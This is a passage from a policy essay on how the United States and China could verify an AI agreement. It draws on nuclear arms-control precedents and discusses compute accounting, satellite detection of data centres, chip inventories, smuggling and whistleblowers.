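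2. A genuine warhead blocks part of the beam. At one position, it lets through enough neutrons for 700 bubbles. This number is secret, because the numbers from all the positions together form a picture of the warhead.
3. The host, working alone, preloads the detectors for that position with 500 bubbles, the difference between 1,200 and 700.
4. The inspector decides at random which preloaded detector goes behind the template and which goes behind the object under test.
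5. The beam passes through both objects, and the two sides count the bubbles. If both objects are genuine, every detector at every position shows about 1,200.

The inspector could have predicted 1,200 bubbles before the inspection, so the reading contains no information about the warhead's design. The count varies randomly by about 35 bubbles either way, and it would vary by the same amount with no warhead there.

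Suppose the host presents a fake that lets through 800 bubbles' worth of neutrons. With an honest preload, the detector would show 1,300. The host could hide this by preloading a detector with only 400 bubbles, but it cannot control where that detector goes.

| Bubbles after the test | Behind the genuine template | Behind the fake |
|---|---|---|
| **Detector preloaded with 500** | 1,200 | 1,300 |
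| **Detector preloaded with 400** | 1,100 | 1,200 |

The host escapes detection only if the inspector happens to put the 400 detector behind the fake, a one-in-two chance. Each repeat of the test halves the host's chance of escaping, so after five rounds it is 1 in 32. Glaser and Goldston (2015), in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, put the inspector's confidence after five rounds at 95 per cent. A failed attempt could also expose secrets, because a reading of 1,300 or 1,100 shows how the fake and the real warhead differ.

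An honest host could leak information in the same way by placing a warhead crookedly. Glaser and Goldston therefore suggest photographing the detectors after the test without developing the film. The host checks the detectors in private and releases them only if they show nothing secret. The inspector can then compare them with the developed photographs to make sure the host has not altered them.

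The 2014 paper relied on computer simulations. In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) tested the method on five-centimetre cubes of aluminium and steel hidden under a hood. An arrangement identical to the template gave flat readings, as expected, and three altered arrangements stood out clearly. A fourth, with one steel cube replaced by aluminium, was harder to distinguish, since chance alone would produce such a reading about 1.3 per cent of the time. The test used seven detectors, one beam energy, one viewing angle and no nuclear material. Other physicists have tested a related method, described in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, that places an encrypting filter in the beam. No arms treaty has used either method.

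Several of these ideas suit computers better than warheads. A data centre could compute a cryptographic fingerprint of its records, which would serve the same purpose as the undeveloped film. After the host had committed to those records, the verifier could choose at random which ones to examine. Digital files also match exactly or not at all, so statistical noise would not affect the comparison.

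The template has no obvious equivalent in an AI agreement. Glaser's method shows that one object matches another, but a notice rule depends on how much compute a run used, and large runs need not be alike. The method also does not show that a state has declared everything. Glaser and Goldston set aside the problem of undeclared warheads, and even a perfect test of declared data centres would miss a secret one.

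### Measuring each other's explosions

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but neither ratified the treaty until 1990. The Reagan administration doubted that distant seismometers could measure an explosion accurately enough. It preferred to lower a cable into the ground near the bomb and measure how fast the shock wave crushed it from the bottom up, which would indicate the explosion's power. Soviet officials favoured seismometers, which did not require foreigners at their test site.

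The United States and the Soviet Union tried both methods in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada in August, and American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan in September. The instruments recorded the shock in the surrounding rock, so the design of the bombs stayed secret, but the cable was close enough that the host worried it might pick up other information. In 1990 the two countries signed a verification protocol that provided for both methods, and the treaty took effect that December.

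*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) credits the experiment with helping arms control to progress. It probably did, though relations were improving anyway and the INF Treaty was already in force. Amodo presents the experiment as a model for research on AI verification. The United States and China could, for example, install a monitoring device in a small data centre, train a model of no value there, and have engineers from both countries check the device's readings. Neither government would have to promise anything about its real training runs.

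A joint test of AI monitors would have to be more adversarial than the one in 1988. A monitor on AI chips must work against engineers who want to deceive it, whereas neither host in 1988 was trying to disguise the size of its explosion. Each country would therefore need one team that tried to fool the device and another that tried to steal secrets through it. The results would become outdated quickly, since new chips and training software arrive every year or two.

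In *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), Panda and James McKeon, who both come from nuclear policy, urge AI researchers to prepare the technical work now, even if an agreement seems unlikely. They warn that the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political and expect the same for AI. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), Shih, Song and their American, Chinese and European co-authors draw on past cooperation to explore the possibilities and limits of checking AI commitments. They want to turn broad policy goals into specific, verifiable claims, as the INF negotiators did when they let inspectors check a ban on missile production by measuring what left a factory gate. They also call for further testing and for research on verification that both countries can trust.

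### Borrowing from nuclear safeguards

The IAEA's regular inspections, known as safeguards, check that a country's civilian nuclear material is not going into weapons, whereas arms control treaties let rivals check each other. Panda and McKeon observe that writers on AI often do not distinguish between the two. The difference affects which tools a bilateral agreement could borrow.

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looks for AI equivalents of 24 safeguards tools and discusses three in detail. Krawec rates a database of public information as highly feasible. The IAEA's own database collects news reports, company announcements, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day, and analysts confirm or discard each item. An AI version could track chip shipments and model releases without anyone's permission. Krawec gives a medium rating to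 voluntary reports by AI companies, which depend on the companies' goodwill. Mandatory lists of all the hardware in a data centre get a low rating because no international body has the power to demand them.

These ratings show how easy each tool would be to introduce, not how much a suspicious rival could learn from it. A state that hid a training run would also try to keep it out of the news, so the database might miss it. Hardware lists would be far more useful for checking a notice rule, and two governments could exchange them directly, as the United States and Russia exchanged data on their missiles. But the United States and Russia owned their missiles, while governments in an AI agreement would first need the legal power to demand lists of chips from companies.

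## What is the least that an agreement would have to check?

An AI agreement has to turn a political aim into a claim that an outsider can check, as the INF Treaty's rules for Votkinsk did. Shih and colleagues describe three complementary ways of checking such claims, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, but a state has to know what the claim is before it can choose among them. The wording of the claim also determines how much each side has to show.

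### From a political aim to a claim

Suppose that Washington and Beijing each want warning before the other makes a large advance in AI. No inspector can measure an advance that has not happened yet. But the most capable models have tended to come from the largest training runs, and engineers can measure the size of a run in FLOP. The two governments could therefore agree on a claim such as this: between January and June, nobody on our territory carried out a training run above 10^26 FLOP on covered chips without giving notice first. (Covered chips are the AI chips that the agreement requires the parties to count or monitor.)

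A state could keep to a limit on training compute and still gain harmful capabilities. Its developers may find a better training method, or may get new abilities out of a finished model by letting it reason for longer, which Daley notes requires no new training run. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, warn that a rule such as "fewer than X FLOP" may not achieve governments' aim of preventing harmful capabilities. They treat writing good rules as a separate unsolved problem and ask how one state could confirm that another is obeying an existing rule.

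A verifier should count compute rather than AI's other inputs. Training data and algorithms take up little space, and electricity and water have many other uses. Thousands of high-end AI chips fill a large building, and the chips do little besides AI, so a verifier who tracks them has fewer unrelated activities to examine.

### Four tasks behind one sentence

The IAEA distinguishes between declarations that are correct and declarations that are complete. Baker and colleagues start from this distinction and arrive at four tasks. The verifier has to establish that:

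1. the other state has described its declared uses of AI chips accurately;
2. those uses, as described, obey the rule;
3. the declared data centres did no other large-scale work;
4. there are no undeclared data centres, and no large scattered collections of chips, that could break the rule.

If all four hold, no large-scale violation can have taken place, because any computation is either declared or undeclared, and an undeclared one must have run in either a known data centre or a hidden one.

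Even a one-line notice rule needs all of these tasks, because each blocks a different way of cheating. Suppose China wants to carry out a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP without telling the United States. It could record the run as inference, or record it correctly but send no notice and hope that nobody adds up the figures. It could also leave several months of a data centre's activity out of the records, or use a site that the United States does not know about. False notices would be a problem too. If China announced ten runs and carried out two, American officials would not know which announcements deserved attention.

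The agreement is about as strong as its weakest check. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the verifier has a 90 per cent chance of catching a false description, 95 per cent for an honestly recorded breach, 80 per cent for a gap in the records and 20 per cent for a hidden site. A state that cheats carefully would build the hidden site, so the chance of detection for the whole agreement is about 20 per cent. Raising the chance of catching a false description from 90 to 99 per cent would not change that.

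Baker and colleagues note that a state might combine smaller violations. It could do 6 × 10^25 FLOP of the run in unrecorded hours and the other 6 × 10^25 at a hidden site, and neither part would reach the threshold. They suggest a lower trigger for each check, for instance half the agreed threshold, which would catch both parts here.

Some rules require fewer verification tasks. If two states limited only the number of AI chips each may own, the verifier would have to find all the chips but could ignore what they did. A promise to do something, such as giving the other side access to a particular model, requires only the first task, because hidden data centres do not matter if the promised work took place. A notice rule requires all four tasks, but in a lighter form, because the verifier can ignore the purpose of any work that is not training.

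The easiest rule to check is therefore not the least burdensome for a state. A verifier can check a limit on chips without access to anybody's computations, but the limit restricts an entire industry. A notice rule restricts almost nothing, but to check it the verifier has to know how the chips are being used.

### What it takes to confirm a total

Daley bases his analysis on a deliberately demanding version of the notice rule. Under it, neither the United States nor China could carry out a training run above a set amount of computation on covered chips unless it declared the run in advance and accepted monitoring. National law would require AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep records that reveal any tampering. A jointly controlled technical body would compare these records with lists of chips. If the body found a discrepancy, it could request managed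 access, an inspection in which the host may shield agreed items from view.

To see what such a body would have to find out, take a data centre with 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and achieving 40 per cent of that in practice:

20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^18 operations a second

10^26 ÷ (8 × 10^18) = 1.25 × 10^7 seconds, or about 145 days

These are round figures for older chips, roughly in the class of the H200. Chips five times as fast would finish in 29 days.

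To confirm the total, the verifier has to confirm every number in the calculation: how many chips were used, of what kind, for how long, and at what percentage of their capacity. Over the same 145 days, the chips would perform 7.5 × 10^25 operations at 30 per cent use, which requires no notice, and 1.25 × 10^26 at 50 per cent, which does.

The verifier must also find out which chips were working on the same model. Four data centres with 5,000 chips each would perform only 2.5 × 10^25 operations apiece in that time, but together they could complete a run at the threshold. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use groups of about 5,000 chips to illustrate why a verifier might have to monitor fairly small sites. Without restrictions, developers would probably carry out large runs in a few big data centres, but a state trying to hide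 a run would have a reason to spread it across smaller ones.

A verifier could try to show that the chips had no time left for a violation, instead of measuring each run. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. The data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier confirms as much of it as it can, and both sides see how many chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) remain unexplained. The run in the example takes 69 million chip-hours, and 20,000 chips have 175 million available in a year. The verifier therefore has to account for at least 60 per cent of the year's chip-hours to rule out a hidden run at the same rate of use.

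The standard is much stricter for a whole country. If a state had a million such chips, the same run would take up only 0.8 per cent of their time, so the verifier would have to account for more than 99 per cent of it. *Verification for International AI Governance* leaves to political judgement how much it would matter if a perfect system covered only 80 per cent of a state's hardware. In this example, the 200,000 chips left uncovered could complete a threshold run in about two weeks, so 80 per cent looks too low for a rule about runs of this size.

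A notice must also arrive in time to be useful. After 29 days, the 20,000 chips have performed 2 × 10^25 FLOP, but that total doesn't show whether the developer will stop there or continue past the threshold. Daley argues that detecting a run only after the developer has finished and copied the model gives the verifier information but no warning, so he wants evidence during training. The drafters could also add a lower trigger, requiring developers to report any run as it passes 2 × 10^25 FLOP. In this example, the other side would have nearly four months' warning, though much less with faster chips or a larger data centre.

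### Five candidate rules

A notice rule is only one of the narrow rules that two rivals might choose. The table compares it with four others.

| Rule | Evidence needed | What the evidence exposes | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Advance notice of runs above a threshold** | A list of covered chips, an account of their hours and a total for each training run | How much computing power a state has, where it is and when developers use it | A run on hidden chips or spread over many small sites |
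| **A cap on the size of runs** | The same evidence, or proof that the hardware makes large runs impractical | The same information, or little more than the layout of the hardware | The same hidden run, with a stronger motive to attempt it |
| **Certain chips only run finished models** | The wiring between chips and the rate at which data can leave each group | The number and arrangement of the chips | Other chips, and training methods that send little data |
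| **Only models that passed agreed tests may run** | Valid test results, and proof that the tested model is the one in use | Which models run where, and possibly the test questions | Models with abilities that the tests do not reveal |
| **Humans take part in military decisions** | Weapon designs, software and records of use | How weapons work and how armed forces use them | Changes to the software after an inspection |

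Checking a cap requires much the same facts as checking a notice rule, but a state must give something up to comply with a cap. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would restrict the scale of training and some dangerous research until developers could proceed without catastrophic risks. A state could gain more by breaking such a cap than by breaking a notice rule, because it could obtain a model that its rival had agreed not to build, rather than only secrecy. The cap therefore needs a higher chance of detection, by Coe and Vaynman's reasoning.

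Negotiators could make a cap less intrusive with what *Verification for International AI Governance* calls blunt mechanisms, which change the chips or their arrangement so that a very large run becomes slow and expensive. Inspectors would only have to confirm the arrangement and would learn almost nothing about the work. But this could also slow permitted work, and it would probably not prevent every large run. Controls that blocked only forbidden runs would interfere less with the industry but would require far more information about what the chips were doing.

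One such arrangement could support the promise that certain chips only run finished models. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow connection to everything else. The slow connection can carry a chatbot's answers, which are small. Training one model across several groups is harder, because each group has to keep sending the others its adjustments to the model's weights. For a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each, one full set of adjustments comes to two terabytes. At a megabyte a second, which is plenty for text, a single exchange would take 23 days, and training requires a great many exchanges. A group working alone would avoid these exchanges but would need about 62 years to reach 10^26 FLOP.

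The verifier would need access to the cables but not to any code. The main technical doubt is that researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication, so the permitted connection speed might have to fall over time. Buying chips designed for inference would be a weaker solution. The *Summary* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers it likely that powerful AI built under present conditions would kill everyone, says existing inference chips would probably be inefficient for the main stage of training, if they worked at all. A determined state might use them anyway.

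This promise would not cover a state's other chips, but it could make a notice rule much easier to check. If 900,000 of the million chips in the earlier example were in isolated groups, the verifier would have to account in detail for only the remaining 100,000. A threshold run would take 8 per cent of their time, so the verifier could leave almost 8 per cent of it unexplained, compared with less than 1 per cent before.

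A rule that only tested models may run concerns the use of AI more than its development. The verifier would compare the digital fingerprints of the models on working chips with those of the tested models. *Verification for International AI Governance* suggests that a declaration could contain as little as the fingerprint and the identity of the hardware. The verifier would not need to read anyone's conversations with the model, but it would learn which models a state runs and where. Any update to a model would change its fingerprint, so the parties would have to agree on which updates require a new test.

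The tests are the weakest part of this rule. The developer wants to keep the model secret, and the verifier wants to keep its questions secret, because a developer who knew them could prepare the model to pass. Even if engineers solved that problem, a model might have dangerous abilities that the questions did not reveal. MIRI wrote in 2026 that AI was still improving faster than evaluators could learn to test it. The rule also needs nearly complete coverage, because designing a cyber weapon may take little computing.

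*Verification for International AI Governance* considers several kinds of evidence that humans are involved in military decisions. A state could show that a weapon's AI has no access to the firing mechanism, or that the weapon's computer is too weak for full autonomy. It could also record each use and let a neutral party examine the records after a conflict. Inspecting the hardware would probably reveal design secrets unrelated to the agreement, and inspectors would have to repeat the process for every weapon of the same type. The owner could still change the software the next day, or let an automated system elsewhere send the command to fire.

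These methods would do little to check the version of the November understanding that covers only the start of a major operation. Officers at a headquarters make the decision to start one, so inspecting a drone would not show who had made that decision.

### Is a total enough?

A notice rule and a cap both depend on the total number of operations in a training run. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper written at MIRI in 2026, Cankaya considers such totals too coarse to prevent secret development or use of AI. Cankaya imagines a broader agreement under which developers would have to keep their models' step-by-step reasoning readable, run only approved models, and prevent uses such as fraud and covert influence campaigns.

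A verifier can learn little about any of this from a total. Two data centres might each use a million chip-hours on inference, one answering schoolchildren's questions and the other producing propaganda. Cankaya therefore wants evidence that identifies every workload, down to each forward pass (one passage of data through a model). In principle, a verifier with such evidence could check any rule the parties agreed on. Cankaya asks readers whether this is too ambitious.

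Daley defends using the size of a training run as "a feasible warning indicator", without claiming that it measures what a model can do. A large run needs chips, power and coordination, and leaves evidence before the model is ready. He accepts that the parties would have to change the indicator as the technology changed.

Cankaya and Daley have different rules in mind, so their positions conflict less than they seem to. If a state has promised only to announce large runs, its rival needs to know the size of a run and has no reason to examine what a chatbot said. But Cankaya is right that a total needs supporting evidence. If a state reports that a data centre spent 60 per cent of its year on inference, the verifier needs some way to test that figure. Scher and Thiergart doubt that measuring power consumption and similar signals from outside would be enough if the state were trying to disguise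 its work.

A minimal notice rule could therefore combine physical limits on most chips with closer checks on the rest. These checks would require evidence about individual workloads, but only to establish whether each was training, which run it belonged to and how much computation it used. Baker and colleagues similarly limit their scheme to work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for months. Smaller violations could be hidden by measurement error, and looking for them would mean monitoring less powerful computers and even consumer hardware. Baker and colleagues recognise that this limit leaves a gap, since a dangerous use of a finished model may not need many chips, but it also reduces the risk of government overreach. The gap hardly matters for a rule about very large training runs.

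### Why a state may object to records that nobody else reads

A verifier can collect evidence about all of a data centre's network traffic without seeing most of it. In Cankaya's design, devices on the network turn the traffic into cryptographic fingerprints, called commitments. The verifier receives the commitments, while the records stay in the building. Later, the verifier picks some commitments at random, and the owner has to feed the matching records into an isolated set of computers on the same site. These computers repeat the work, check it against the rule and release only a short result in an agreed form. If they find no problem, the verifier may learn only which records passed.

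Support for detailed records extends beyond American researchers. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong argues that AI systems can produce tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did. Dong adds that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing the model's weights or data. This works for limited tasks, but *Verification for International AI Governance* described such proofs in 2025 as still impractical for AI at scale. Dong's article is also about AI oversight in general, so it does not show that Beijing would let an American verifier test Chinese records.

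A government could accept that the filter works and still object to the collection. Cankaya wants the compliance tests to be programmable, so that the parties can check new rules without new equipment, and wants verifiers to be able to re-examine old records with better software. This makes cheating riskier, because a cheat has to get past future tests as well as present ones. But a state that agreed only to announce large training runs would also have installed a system that could examine what its ministries and companies ask their models. A later government might face pressure to allow that. If it refused, its rival could treat the refusal as a sign of guilt, as American officials did with Iraq.

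The records would also be a security risk. A company that normally deletes its customers' conversations might have to keep them, which would give spies and thieves something new to steal. The owner could not quietly destroy the records either, because Cankaya treats a missing record as a failed test.

Under a notice rule, the parties could reduce these risks by listing the permitted tests in the agreement and requiring both governments to approve any new one. They could also record less. The verifier needs to know that a group of chips was doing inference, and the wiring limit can establish this for most chips without a record of any conversation.

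A date for deleting records would also help, but it would limit what the verifier could check. If owners could delete each record after six months, all the records of the 145-day run on 20,000 chips would still exist when it ended, and the verifier would have about five weeks to test them before the owner could delete the first ones. The same run on 10,000 chips would take 290 days, so the owner could delete the records of its first months before the run reached the threshold.

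## What can each side learn without the other's permission?

Records from inside a data centre can only show what happened there. If China or the United States left a site off its list, the other would have to find it another way, starting with national technical means. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by how much cooperation they need. Five need little or none: satellites and other remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers need the host's consent, while location tracking and automatic reports from chips need an agreement on how to make the chips. The first five can reveal large AI facilities but are poor at detecting violations in software or anything that a state works hard to hide.

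### What a satellite image shows

Outsiders can estimate how much power a data centre's computers can use from the cooling units on its roof, because chips turn almost all their electricity into heat. Cottier and Bye (2026) did this for a Huawei campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, published by the research organisation Epoch AI. The campus has three zones of nearly identical buildings, but those in the northern zone have few cooling towers and probably hold no powerful AI chips. Four finished buildings elsewhere on the campus have enough cooling for about 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Water vapour above a tower and coloured blurs where fans were turning suggested that three of the four were running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the first building's start of operation to June 2025 and the third's to August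 2026.

The images did not show which chips were inside, so Cottier and Bye inferred that from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming four months between sale and use. Their estimate was 81,000 H100-equivalents (Nvidia's H100 is an older relative of the H200), with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. At the chip speed and rate of use assumed earlier, the campus could therefore reach 10^26 FLOP in three to eleven and a half weeks. The images cannot show whether it has done so. Epoch AI says on its website, quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may leave outsiders "in the dark about who uses it".

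Huawei did not hide its Horinger site. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a site can be before outsiders miss it. The paper covers AI accelerators, the specialised chips in data centres, but not consumer graphics cards or ordinary processors. It cites a program that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in a sample of satellite images and missed all four below that size. The table combines the paper's descriptions of sites with the time each would need to reach 10^26 FLOP by itself.

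| H100-equivalents | Power | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Appearance from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100,000** | 100 MW | 29 days | Difficult to conceal |
| **10,000** | 10 MW | 290 days | Cooling towers that look odd on so small a building |
| **1,000** | 1 MW | 8 years | Chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket |
| **100** | 0.1 MW | 79 years | Fits in a 12-metre container |

These figures are fairly reassuring for a rule about very large runs. A site small enough to be overlooked would need most of a year to finish a notifiable run, unless it worked with others. But this assumes that nobody is hiding anything. If a state disguised its sites, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden ones of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, the largest of which could finish a notifiable run in a month. They also acknowledge that the 10-megawatt limit rests on a single analysis, and that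 intelligence agencies may do better.

Other sensors add less. Aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites, but a state can close its airspace to them. Instruments that pick up vibration or noise have to be near the site, so a state can use them to confirm a suspicion but not to search a whole country. Intercepted internet traffic reveals little, because during training the chips exchange most of their data inside the building.

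*How to Catch a GPU* divides enforcement into three problems: stopping monitored chips from breaking the rules, bringing all new chips under monitoring, and finding chips that are already hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the third to become unsolvable first, and the other two to remain solvable even if the threshold falls. For monitored chips, they assume that inspectors have continuous access and, as a last resort, can shut down a whole site. For new chips, the last resort is to stop production. They assess only technical feasibility, leaving out legal, commercial and sovereignty frictions, which they say may cause trouble before the technical limits do. They also do not model how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Neither government is likely to let the other shut down its sites to enforce a notice rule, so the paper's findings on the limits of detecting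 hidden sites are more useful here than its solutions to the other two problems.

### Electricity, permits and purchases

Electricity use can rule out some sites as the location of a large training run. If each chip draws about a kilowatt, including its share of the other equipment, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes roughly 70 gigawatt-hours. A site that used less than that in a year cannot have completed the run on such chips, although newer chips would need less energy. A site that used more may have been training a model, answering customers' questions or doing something unrelated to AI, since smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw large amounts of power day and night.

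The verifier also has to get the figures. Wasil and colleagues suggest measuring the grid with devices or obtaining its data through espionage. A site with its own generators might not appear in the grid's records.

Building permits and company documents can give the location, owner and opening date of a data centre, sometimes before a satellite can. A local government notice that a building at Horinger had passed a completion step in September 2026 helped Epoch AI predict that it would open in December. These records can be wrong or incomplete, so the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends using images as an independent check. Banks could also flag unusually large purchases of AI hardware, as they already flag suspected money laundering. That might identify the buyer, but it wouldn't show what the buyer did with the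 chips.

### People who know

An employee can tell the verifier what the chips are computing, which none of these sources can reveal. A data centre employs many kinds of people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) mentions researchers, operators, hardware vendors and the technicians who maintain the cooling. It also suggests watching the chip repair trade and smuggling networks.

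Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, and Baker and colleagues think such programmes could help with every verification task. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Suppose each person who knows has a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. If 200 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 63 per cent. If only 40 know, it falls to 18 per cent, and a government that chose the 40 for their loyalty could reduce it further.

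Money might raise those odds. The American securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information, and three people who reported misconduct at the bank Merrill Lynch shared $83 million. But those informants reported a company to their own government. A Chinese engineer who reported a secret training run to Washington would risk prosecution as a spy, as would an American who reported one to Beijing.

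Wasil and colleagues suggest regular interviews with staff, so that a government cannot simply cut employees off from the verifier. But interviews need the host government's consent, and Baker and colleagues point out that they are less useful if people can lie well. Better lie detectors might help, but governments could abuse them.

### Counting a million chips

Counting chips avoids the need to find every building. Scher and Thiergart favour counting because developers can spread one run over many data centres, while only a few companies can make the chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced ones. The available data on who owns the chips are also more complete than the data on where they are. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has located buildings that hold only 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it looked only for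 large sites. It has traced 15.7 million of the chips, or 78 per cent, to the companies that own them.

To check a country's declaration, the verifier adds up the chips that the country made and imported, subtracts those it exported or scrapped, and compares the result with the declared total. Suppose the country holds a million covered chips and the records are uncertain by 2 per cent. That leaves 20,000 chips unexplained, enough for the 145-day run calculated earlier. The gap may come from broken chips, chips in transit or typing errors, but the verifier cannot distinguish these from chips in a hidden data centre. To rule out a threshold run within a year by counting alone, the verifier would have to reduce the uncertainty to less than 0.8 per cent.

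Real records are not that good. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected a mistake in its ownership data that had inflated the estimated world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent. Governments could demand better data than a research group can collect, but they would have more to count each year. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If the country's stock grew to 2.5 million chips, the same 2 per cent would leave 50,000 unexplained, enough for a threshold run in 58 days.

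The error would matter more on the American side. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. If China held a million chips and the United States seven million, an error of 2 per cent would leave 140,000 American chips unexplained, enough to complete a training run in three weeks. American records would have to be about seven times as accurate as Chinese ones to give Beijing the same assurance as Washington. It would help that most of the figures would come from five American companies, which own over two-thirds of the world's AI compute.

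Registration at the factory would reduce the error, because each chip would enter the list before anyone could divert it. Serial numbers would let the verifier match individual chips instead of comparing totals, and would reveal if an owner listed the same chip at two sites. Spot counts would then show whether the listed chips were where the owner said. If 1 per cent of them were missing, a check of 300 chosen at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one gap. (Location checks built into the chips could replace some of these visits.)

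Spot checks of listed chips cannot find chips that were never listed. Registration would also come too late for the millions of chips already in use, so the two states would have to start with an inventory that both found credible. Washington can ask Nvidia for its sales records, but it would need Beijing's consent to station anyone at a Chinese chip factory or to count chips in a Chinese data centre.

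### Smuggled, home-made and rented

*Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI compute. It combines two estimates, one based on known cases of chips leaving legal channels and the other on the number of sellers in China and how much each sells. Their medians are similar, about 530,000 and 700,000, but the combined estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That range is 65 times as wide as the 20,000 unexplained chips in the example, mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is discovered. Epoch AI assumes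 between 10 and 80 per cent.

Trade statistics and shop listings offer independent clues. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The advertised stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS considered the data patchy and probably unreliable.

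Even direct counts can leave large gaps. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's own checks found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000, according to press reports that Epoch AI quotes. The Associated Press' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Megaspeed blocked some inspections, and that Nvidia has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China. A rival government would start with less information than Nvidia, which was the supplier and knew exactly what to look for.

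Beijing may not know where all the smuggled chips are either. Selling them is legal in China, and dozens of dealers do so. The owners would also have a reason to keep them off any register that American officials could read, since the serial numbers would help identify the smugglers. An honest Chinese declaration could therefore be badly wrong.

Customs data miss the chips that China makes itself. Huawei now supplies more of the country's AI compute than Nvidia does, measured by the chips' rated speed, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. By March 2026 it had sold an estimated 1.5 million chips of the two types used at Horinger. Outsiders can still roughly estimate the most Huawei could produce, because it is short of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own usable supply of such memory in 2028,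 it would produce only about 11 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. That gives an upper limit on China's total, but one far too imprecise to reveal 20,000 missing chips.

Companies can also rent computing power from chips located in neither country. Chinese companies have remote access to about a million H100-equivalents abroad in 2026 and could have access to 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). That forecast predates the American restrictions of November. Tang reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) that the new rule also requires overseas data centres that serve companies in China to identify their end users. Washington can demand this because the chips are American. Beijing has no comparable way to learn what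 American companies rent abroad.

### When watching looks like spying

Satellites and trade statistics do not interfere with a state's courts, borders or machines, so they intrude little on its sovereignty in the legal sense. But how much each side can learn depends on its own abilities and on how open its rival is. American analysts probably have better satellites and certainly have better access to chip suppliers. Chinese analysts can read American building permits, company reports and newspapers, while China publishes much less. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) found that published estimates of China's data centre capacity differed by a factor of 15, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own figures for Chinese AI computing as lower bounds.

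A government is also likely to tolerate some of these methods and punish others. It can do little about a satellite overhead, but if it discovers that its rival has broken into the power grid's records or recruited an engineer, it will regard that as an attack, whatever the purpose. American politicians are already alert to such spying. House lawmakers questioned Huang for more than 11 hours about Nvidia's business and his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials reportedly suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang denies sharing sensitive information and does not believe the executive was a spy.

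Secret sources are also awkward to use. If an informant told Washington about an undeclared Chinese site, American officials could hardly present the evidence without endangering the informant, and Beijing could dismiss an accusation made without evidence. The officials might instead use the tip to decide where to point a satellite, then raise the matter with pictures they could show.

An agreement could make the least hostile methods work better. Wasil and colleagues suggest commitments like those in the START treaties, in which each side promised not to interfere with the other's means of observation and shared data to help the other interpret what it saw. For data centres, the two governments might promise not to hide cooling equipment from satellites. They would then have to decide what counts as hiding it, because a company may have good commercial reasons to build a data centre underground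 or beside a lake, and the promise would limit its freedom to do so.

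## Can a data centre prove what it computed without revealing its secrets?

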